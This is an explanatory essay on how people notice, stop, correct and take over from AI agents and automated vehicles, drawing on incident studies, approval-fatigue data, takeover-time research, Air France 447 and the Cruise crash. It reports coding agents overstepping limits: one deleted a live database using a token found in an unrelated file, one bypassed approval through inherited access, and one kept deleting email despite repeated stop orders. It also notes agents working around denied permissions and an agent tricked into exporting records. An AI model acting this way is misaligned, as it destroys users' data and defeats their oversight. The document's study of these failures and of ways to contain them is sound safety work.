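An operator who gives a new direction can usually wait while the agent replans. An operator who corrects an agent is trying to affect one action that has already started or is about to, so she can easily be too late. A correction has up to five steps:

1. Someone notices that the action is wrong.
2. They reach a control that can affect it.
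3. The agent complies.
4. The action halts in a safe state.
5. Someone repairs the damage already done.

Suppose a software agent is tidying a company's shared drive and starts deleting a folder of signed contracts that it has mistaken for duplicates. To stop it, the user has to notice the folder's name in a long list of routine deletions and then find a stop button, which is harder if she only has her phone. The agent then has to stop at once instead of finishing the batch. To recover the contracts already deleted, she needs a copy that the agent hasn't deleted.

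Stopping an agent partway through a task does not always leave it in a safe state, which designers can easily overlook because stopping sounds safe. If an agent is transferring 500 chairs from one warehouse's stock records to another's, and is stopped after subtracting them from the first but before adding them to the second, the chairs will be missing from both. The software has to complete both changes or cancel both. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, so its stop button should lock the joints.

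### The time available

A stop prevents the damage only if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>execute</sub> < *t*<sub>irreversible</sub>

To stop an action while it can still be undone, a person must notice the problem, choose a response, and reach the control and halt the action in less time than it takes for the action to become irreversible. Both times are measured from when the action begins. Designers can help people respond faster or keep the action reversible for longer.

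On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login detail did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to delete the backups too.

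If Crane had been watching and had taken two seconds to spot the command, four to realise that it affected live data and three to reach a stop button, the nine seconds would have been over before he could stop anything. Even an instant stop might not have helped, because the agent had already sent its command and Railway's computers were carrying out the deletion. A better time to intervene was earlier, while the agent was searching unrelated files for a token.

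Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the limit was nine seconds. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletion commands from programs took effect immediately. Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour period to those commands, citing the incident. Crane's alert would have been well within the new limit.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reported that the company had restored the database and that the backups had only looked unavailable. But the recovery came too late to prevent disruption. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he had gone back to a three-month-old copy. By then, people were arriving to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

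### A study of 695 reported incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University analysed 695 incidents, including the PocketOS deletion. They examined how the interaction between people and agents breaks down, and how this changes as agents do more on their own.

They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They looked for records that involved any of 98 agent products, were tagged "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and checked each against its news sources. They excluded 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 without actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

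The researchers developed their categories from the incidents, starting with a random sample of 200 and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They also coded each incident's level of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. At high autonomy, the agent led, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well, then divided the rest between them. An incident could show several failure modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

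| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
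| | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
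| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or transfer control doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | People can't undo the action, correct the result or get redress | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
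| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or work they once did themselves | 54 | 5 |

Five of these modes closely match the steps of a correction. Limited visibility prevents people from noticing a problem. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had gone. Insufficient control includes having no control within reach. A man in Germany could not use his phone to stop his Alexa speaker playing loud music at 2 a.m. in his empty flat, and it stopped only when police went in and unplugged it.

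No one intervened in time to stop the PocketOS deletion. The same was true when someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. In an example of intervention failure, an Australian telephone company's software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. For repair, the researchers cite an agent that was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member, who had never dealt with the agent, from a waiting list. When its user told it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

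No mode covers an action that stops in an unsafe state. The incidents mostly involve software, so they would rarely include a case like a robot dropping its load when someone presses stop.

The counts cover only publicised incidents, so they can't show how often agents fail. They also leave out successful corrections, because an agent that a user stops in time doesn't make the news. Of the 60 cases without timely intervention, 54 involved high-autonomy agents. This fits the idea that autonomous agents leave people less time to intervene, but Wang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and no rate can be calculated without knowing how many agents were running at each level of autonomy. They also note that the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

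The collection is also incomplete. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 met their criteria. If that sample is typical, they missed roughly 230 incidents, though all 23 fit the existing failure modes. Of the 695 collected incidents, 453 were low-autonomy cases, including many conversations with chatbots, which differ greatly from an agent working alone on a database.

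The study's cases are more useful than its counts. Wang and colleagues argue that people need options between handing over the whole task and switching the agent off. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been set up only to report, it would have given him a list.

### Approval and its cost in attention

If an agent must ask before an irreversible step, the operator no longer has to rush to stop it, because the step can't begin until she decides. However, she has to attend to every request, even when the agent is right. Mitchell's approval fatigue results from demanding too much of her attention.

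Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone shows little about how carefully users check them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

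An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught just six of the 116 it missed, so adding the tired human reviewer to the checker would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. People might do better if the checker sent them only the few doubtful cases.

Anthropic published these results to justify making its checker the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than someone protecting their own company's database. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain by a lack of personal stakes, because the stakes did not change during a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

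*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in ordinary code review. It compared reviewers' early and late decisions about code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. The submissions did not get larger, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Submissions also waited about three and a half times longer or more for a review, so Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the results better than the possibility that reviewers had learned the agents' code was good.

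Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Experienced users may partly make up for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the agent instead of approving each action, which gives them time to stop an action that takes ten minutes but not one that takes nine seconds.

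Operators may give requests more thought if the agent asks fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. The wording of a request matters too. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A list of the files the command will change would help the operator more, if the software can work that out in advance.

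### Staged execution and rollback

Often the software can't work it out in advance, so another approach is to let the agent act on a provisional copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a system that does this for a computer's files. The agent sees its changes as if they had happened, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself. YoloFS also saves the current state after every command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.

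They built it after analysing 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the victim could recover, the harm was permanent in 40 per cent and took substantial effort to repair in another 29 per cent. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These percentages have the same limitation as Wang's counts, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored.

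Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. After seeing the list of changes, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, as when a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part, and some might have made the same mistake. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with it and 0.9 times without it.

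Staging moves much of the operator's work to the end. After a long session she may have hundreds of changes to review, and approval fatigue could return. Other people also have to wait for the finished work. Safin and Balta point out that the system receiving the changes must be able to hold provisional entries, or someone has to build a separate layer that can. Railway's website staged changes for review, but the PocketOS agent sent its command by another route.

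Rollback returns a system to a saved state, or checkpoint, after an agent's action has taken effect. (Safin and Balta use "checkpoint" to mean a fixed pause at which a person reviews the work.) Rollback needs storage, and it can discard good work along with the bad. If a user spends the afternoon editing a report while an agent reorganises her files, restoring the whole disk to its state at noon will erase her edits. YoloFS avoids this by recording the agent's changes separately. The saved copies must also be kept where the agent can't delete them. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records versions of a project, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can erase.

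Neither method can take back information once it has been shared. If a program reads a password and sends it to a stranger, restoring the file does not make the password secret again, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens such files. An email to a client can't be taken back either, though an agent could hold it in an outbox for ten minutes before sending it.

### Narrow permissions

If an agent lacks permission to delete a database, no one needs to stop it from doing so. The agent found a token that Crane had created for managing web addresses, and Crane did not know that the token could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens for a single project, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. They were partly talking about different limits, because a project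 token restricts which project a program can act in, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do there.

An agent should also have its own permissions rather than inherit a person's. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues report that this let Kiro bypass a second person's approval, and that the agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

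Limits work best when they apply to the effect of an action. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the limits covered an agent's built-in file tools but not the command line, where the agent could do the same thing. Blocking one deletion command also leaves several others available. YoloFS attaches its rules to the files, so they apply whichever tool or command the agent uses.

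Narrow permissions can block actions that the user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox, which confines a program to an approved area, is safe but needs new settings for each new capability. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that permissions chosen in advance may not suit a later situation. People then switch the protection off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. A temporary exception, covering one folder for ten minutes, would have given the user what he wanted at much less risk.

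### A stop control outside the conversation

An agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of an alignment director at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

A typed "stop" is only another message for the agent to process. The agent may not read it until it finishes the current batch, or may give it less weight than the original task. Instructions can also be lost when a session grows long and the software condenses the agent's record of it. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which this happened.

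A dependable stop control works whether or not the agent understands the instruction to stop. It might end the program, revoke the agent's access tokens or block the next action in the software that carries it out. A remote operator must be able to use it from a phone as well as a computer. It should also stop any action the agent has already passed to another company, which usually requires that company to offer a way to cancel.

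Ending the program makes the agent lose its place and may leave a job half done. It also ends the task, so it goes further than correction. A pause is often better. Stopping and then resuming is the lowest level in Herrmann's taxonomy, and software can provide it by finishing the current small step and holding the next. The operator still needs to be able to end the program when the current step is itself the problem. Someone has to test that control regularly, because a control that people use once a year may fail without anyone noticing.

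### Conflict for control

Sometimes the agent accepts a correction and then reverses it. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) studies conflict for control, in which a person and a machine keep overriding each other's commands. This can occur when both have the authority to take over.

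In one example, a robot is exploring a disaster site. Its software compares the robot's speed with the speed it would need to reach its goal efficiently, and takes control if the gap is large. An operator who slows down to look at something interesting therefore appears to be driving badly. The software takes over and heads for the goal, the operator takes back control, and the software detects poor driving again.

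A second version of the software used a webcam to estimate from the operator's head position whether she was looking at the screen. It also used another program's estimate of where she was trying to go, based on the robot's path and angle. The software left her in control if she seemed to be exploring on purpose, and took over if she was looking away while the robot was moving.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot with both versions, in varying order, while occasionally solving puzzles meant to distract them. The experimenters counted an average of 9.92 conflicts per run with the old version and 4.77 with the new one. The participants' own counts averaged 9.00 and 3.85. Collisions averaged 1.23 per run with the old version and 0.23 with the new one, and ten people had none with the new version, compared with five with the old one. (The paper gives p = 0.23 for the difference in collisions,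 which looks like a misprint for 0.023, given its other figures.) Completion time and reported workload did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that a machine can cause fewer conflicts if it has some information about what the operator is doing. The evidence is weaker for real rescues because the participants were few, mostly young and not professional operators. The new version still produced almost five conflicts in a run of about four and a half minutes. Where a wrong takeover could injure someone, a simpler rule may be safer: after the operator takes control, the software can warn her but can't take control back for a set time unless she stops responding.

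This conflict also arises with software agents, though less visibly. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but if she objected to the result, the agent is working around her decision. A "no" button could let her choose between "not this way" and "don't do this at all", and the software could block other routes to the same result if she chooses the second.

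### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these controls for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

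The article covers most of the steps of a correction, including the safe state, which designers tend to forget. But it sets no response time, so a stop button that takes effect after ten seconds could meet its wording and still act too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but does not limit how many approvals a system may request.

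These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products under EU safety law. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside both groups, unless someone put it to a high-risk use.

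## Handing control to the human and back

An operator who stops a robot at a doorway only needs to know that it shouldn't go through. To take over, she also needs to know where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what it should do instead. It may keep moving while she works this out.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which control passed to the human and back. Participants did a memory test to keep their minds busy while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. At an unpredictable moment, the car detected a crash seven seconds ahead and asked them to take over. They had to stop the test, take control, pull out to pass the crash and return to their lane. Once the car was steady, they handed control back.

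A handover like this has six steps:

1. Something triggers it, in this case the crash ahead.
2. The agent warns the person with a sound, a light or a vibration.
3. The person rebuilds a picture of the situation, including the car's speed, the nearby traffic and the reason for the request.
4. Authority passes to the person, usually when he presses a button, brakes or steers.
5. He stabilises the vehicle and deals with the problem.
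6. He returns control, and the agent checks that it can carry on.

The steps don't always come in this order. Authority can pass before the person has any picture of the situation.

In a planned handover, control passes at a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, so the person can prepare. In a requested handover, the agent meets something it can't handle and asks a person to take over while it can still keep control for a while. In a forced handover, the agent gives up control at once, or the person has to take it because the agent is making a mistake.

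The hardest handovers are those forced by a situation the agent can't handle. Bainbridge noted that something is usually already wrong by then. If the agent has been compensating for the problem, as the Boeing 747's autopilot was, the person must control the machine skilfully as soon as they take over. A fault that stops the agent from coping, such as a broken sensor, may also deprive the person of the same information.

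### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

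The table shows what happened when researchers changed one condition within a study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 s longer | Statistically significant |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | 1.19 s longer | Five or fewer studies |
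| Other traffic, against none | 0.49 s longer | Five or fewer studies |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, against no task | 0.29 s longer | Statistically significant |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s shorter | Five or fewer studies |
| A request, against no request | 0.58 s shorter | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s shorter | Statistically significant |
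| Sound or vibration, against a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter | Five or fewer studies |

Zhang and colleagues think the result in the first row arises because drivers who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take over, not because extra time dulls their reactions. They conclude that engineers should give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect trouble from further away, and should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

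The average takeover times may be too low because many of the drivers had recent practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had taken over a few minutes earlier. Someone whose car has driven itself for months without a takeover request would probably be slower. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, who would be the most likely to crash.

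A newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, also found that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. But it found longer takeover times for urgent requests and shorter ones in heavy traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. Studies define urgency differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, designers shouldn't assume that heavy traffic speeds up or slows down takeovers.

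### How much time to give them

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. After reviewing 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, proposed this rule for setting it:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time for the manoeuvre itself and covers errors in the prediction. From studies that recommended a budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, or 8.65 seconds in total. A car at 100 km/h covers about 240 metres in that time, so it has to detect the problem from at least that far away.

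The six-second figure depends heavily on which time budgets researchers tested. Liang and colleagues list nine example studies that compared two or more budgets. In six of them, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, so a longer one might have done better. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments, but some researchers found that drivers understood the situation poorly with that budget, or that it would not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

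A budget can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want the budget to adapt to the driver and the road, so the car would have to predict the takeover time before making the request. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can already help with this. There is less evidence for cameras that track attention, which also work badly in poor light, and wearable devices that estimate mental state are even less reliable. If the prediction is wrong for a driver who has just fallen asleep, adding a few seconds to the budget won't give him enough time to take over.

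### Hands on the wheel

In many studies, takeover time ends when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without knowing why they need to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready barely changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. However, understanding a situation takes longer when it is more complex.

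*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the switch for manual driving sooner. But once the researchers had accounted for drivers' spare mental capacity, awareness explained little more of the variation in takeover time. Takeover time is therefore a poor measure of whether a driver has understood the road.

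A quick takeover may be a sign of trouble. In the analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration or braking, sharper sideways movement, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The quick takeovers may not have caused the crashes, since an emergency could produce both a fast response and a violent manoeuvre.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. They excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, and studied 6,206 of the takeovers. In 65.6 per cent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, so the driver and the system were briefly both acting on the car.

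Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision in 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they had taken control.

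The most dangerous moment often came after the driver was officially in charge but before his braking had taken effect. Wang and Zhou therefore think cars should keep assessing the gap after the system disengages. The timing doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse, because the gap was already shrinking, a car takes time to slow down, and nobody can tell what the system would have done if it had stayed on.

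### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, describes the last minutes. The engines and control surfaces worked normally throughout. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the first speed display recovered after about half a minute.

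| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right seat says "I have the controls" |
| 11 s | The co-pilot in the left seat says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

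The flight had already had a planned handover about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, when the captain left to rest. The right-seat pilot had briefed the relief pilot on the turbulence and the radio contacts, and BEA judged that this conveyed the necessary information. But the captain did not explicitly say who would replace him as commander, or leave instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead. The left-seat pilot then gradually took the lead without anyone acknowledging the change.

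The autopilot forced the second handover by disconnecting, with an alarm, after the computers detected that the speed measurements disagreed. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed, which may have led the pilots to fear that they were flying too fast. Another alarm, a continuous tone, sounded for 34 of the next 46 seconds.

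The autopilot also left the aircraft in an awkward state. It was near its maximum altitude and had just been slowing for turbulence. The engines were turning at 84 per cent on the cockpit scale, but level flight needed 95 per cent. Within two seconds, the aircraft had rolled more than eight degrees to the right without anyone touching the controls.

The right-seat pilot took over very quickly by the measure used in driving studies. He worked hard to level the wings but also pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. BEA attributes the first excessive movement to startle and lack of practice at high altitude, but could not establish why he kept pulling. In less than a minute, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly, and it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

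The left-seat pilot could not easily see the right-seat pilot's hand movements because the two sidesticks are separate. He noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, then resumed looking for the fault. Later he said "controls to the left" and took over, but the right-seat pilot took control back almost at once without saying so. About two minutes later, both were moving their sticks at the same time.

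The pilots would have had to press a button to reconnect the autopilot, but the flight director, which draws bars on the display to show where to point the nose, reappeared several times by itself. It returned in a new mode, with the bars indicating a climb. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the bars, which would have made the stall warning seem wrong.

When the captain returned, he needed the co-pilots to explain the situation. Klein's senior anaesthetist caught up in a few words because a colleague understood what had happened, but these co-pilots could only tell the captain that they had lost control and tried everything. The stall warning was now misleading as well. The computers rejected the readings it depended on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped deep in the stall and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct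 response.

A forced handover of this kind does not usually end in a crash. Earlier crews who lost their speed readings at cruising altitude stayed close to their flight path, but they also failed to use the emergency procedure, and many doubted the stall warning. Neither of Air France 447's co-pilots had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. BEA concluded that the safety plan relied on the crew to steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. When surprise kept the crew from steadying the aircraft, they could not diagnose the fault either.

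### Driving from a distance

A remote driver has to take over without feeling the vehicle move, and she sees events after a delay. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a car only after it has stopped.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven companies how long signals take to travel between car and operator. The figures below are one-way times.

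| Company | Reported delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US operators, 250 to overseas operators |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to operator, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No average or worst-case figure |

Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No one has identified an equivalent limit for advice, and there is no federal standard for it. Most of the companies in the table use their connections to give advice, so their figures are less alarming than they look. Tesla's delay matters more because its operators can drive remotely, but Tesla did not disclose it.

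Delay does more harm in driving because the operator is constantly reacting to the results of her own steering. She sees the car drifting left and steers right, but the picture is old and her command also takes time to arrive. By then the car may need less correction, or the opposite one. By Motional's figures, the picture and the command would together take 380 milliseconds. In that time a car travels 1.7 metres at 10 mph and about five metres at 30 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time. Advice about something that lasts, such as a lane closure, avoids this problem.

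A remote driver may learn to allow for a steady delay, but not for one that jumps from 140 to 500 milliseconds. A low speed limit is therefore a sensible precaution, though it means remote driving is suitable for moving a taxi back from floodwater but not for rescuing a car in fast traffic. If the connection fails partway through, the car has to stop safely by itself, which it may not be able to do if the driver took over because the car couldn't handle the situation.

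### Making the transfer less abrupt

An agent can make a handover easier by continuing to do part of the task while the person catches up. For example, a car might return the steering first and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead for a few more seconds. This would help in the takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, where the gap kept closing after the system disengaged.

Reducing autonomy in stages gives the person more modes to understand, and a stage is useful only if they know what the machine has stopped doing. When the speed readings failed on Air France 447, the flight controls switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, which still helped to hold the aircraft level but no longer prevented a stall. The left-seat pilot read the change aloud, but BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have grasped what it meant and may have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

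In shared control, the person and the agent steer together. In a car, for example, the driver can feel the wheel push gently against a bad movement, which helps him get used to steering again while the car limits his mistakes. This works only if each side can sense what the other is doing, which the A330's separate sidesticks made difficult. The designer also has to decide whose input takes priority when they disagree, or the two may work against each other, as Panagopoulos's operators and robot did.

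A machine that can hold a stable state should usually do so before handing over control. The hospital robot can stand still for a minute while its operator looks around. A car can slow down and stay in its lane, and Liang and colleagues include such measures in the normal takeover sequence. An aircraft can't stop, and holding its last settings may not be safe either. Five seconds after Air France 447's autopilot disconnected, the system locked the engines at their existing thrust, which was too low for level flight. The designer needs to work out in advance which state the machine can sustain in each phase of the job.

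An early warning can also make the transfer more gradual. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) examines releasing a scent before the audible request in cars that let the driver stop watching the road. The scent may prepare drivers only once they have learned what it means, so it might not help in a first emergency. Simpler measures may help more. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest showing films or messages on a fixed display instead.

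### Giving control back

Returning control to the agent is also a handover, and this time the agent is the one that lacks information about what happened. It has to check what has changed before it continues, as the hospital robot had to after the nurse freed it. If a driver has left the motorway to avoid a crash, a car that resumes its stored route might try to go back to the motorway.

Returning control to an agent should require action from both sides. The person offers control, the agent confirms that it can accept and states what it will do next, and the person watches until it has done so. On Air France 447, the flight director reappeared without any of these steps. A recovered agent can announce that it is available, but it should not start giving instructions to someone who is busy with the problem it left them.

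### When nobody can take over

Sometimes no human can take over because the driver is asleep, the operator is helping another car, or the connection has failed. The agent then needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a fallback state for a vehicle that cannot continue, such as being parked at the roadside. Several companies told Markey that their cars do this if they can't reach an operator in time. His office pointed out that this assumes the car can pull off the road without help.

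A driverless car can make a mistake when pulling over, as in any other manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

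In its recall filing that November, Cruise explained that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. The classification was wrong, but the car's fallback was suited to it, since moving out of traffic is often reasonable after a side impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

Stopping wherever the car happens to be is also risky, because it may cause another crash in a fast lane or block an ambulance in a narrow street. After a collision, however, the car should normally stay still until a person has checked under and around it, because someone may be there whom its sensors can't detect. The exception is when staying is clearly more dangerous, as it would be on a railway crossing. A remote operator may not be able to make that check through the car's cameras, so the company also needs a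 way to reach people at the scene.

Designers therefore can't choose one fallback for every event. The agent has to choose among several when its perception is least trustworthy. For the taxi in the flooded street, pulling over to the kerb could be the worst choice, because roads slope towards the gutter and the water is deepest there.

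## When agents ask for help and whether an operator is free

The flooded taxi might do better to ask an operator where to stop, if someone answers in time. Before asking, an agent has to weigh the mistake it might make alone against the drawbacks of asking and waiting.

### When asking is worth the wait

The basic rule is to ask when

*p* × *H* > *a* + *w* × *t*

The left side is the expected loss from acting alone, which is the chance *p* that the action goes wrong multiplied by the harm *H* if it does. On the right, *a* is the loss from taking up the operator's attention, *w* is the loss from each minute of waiting, and *t* is the expected wait in minutes.

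Suppose the hospital robot reaches a shiny patch of floor that may be a spill. It estimates a 4 per cent chance of skidding and dropping its load, which would take staff 100 minutes to put right, so driving on takes an expected four minutes of staff time. Asking takes one minute of the operator's time, plus half a minute of a nurse's time for each minute of delay. If the wait is two minutes, asking takes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 minutes of staff time, so the robot should ask. If the wait is ten minutes, asking takes six, so it should drive on. The break-even wait is six minutes.

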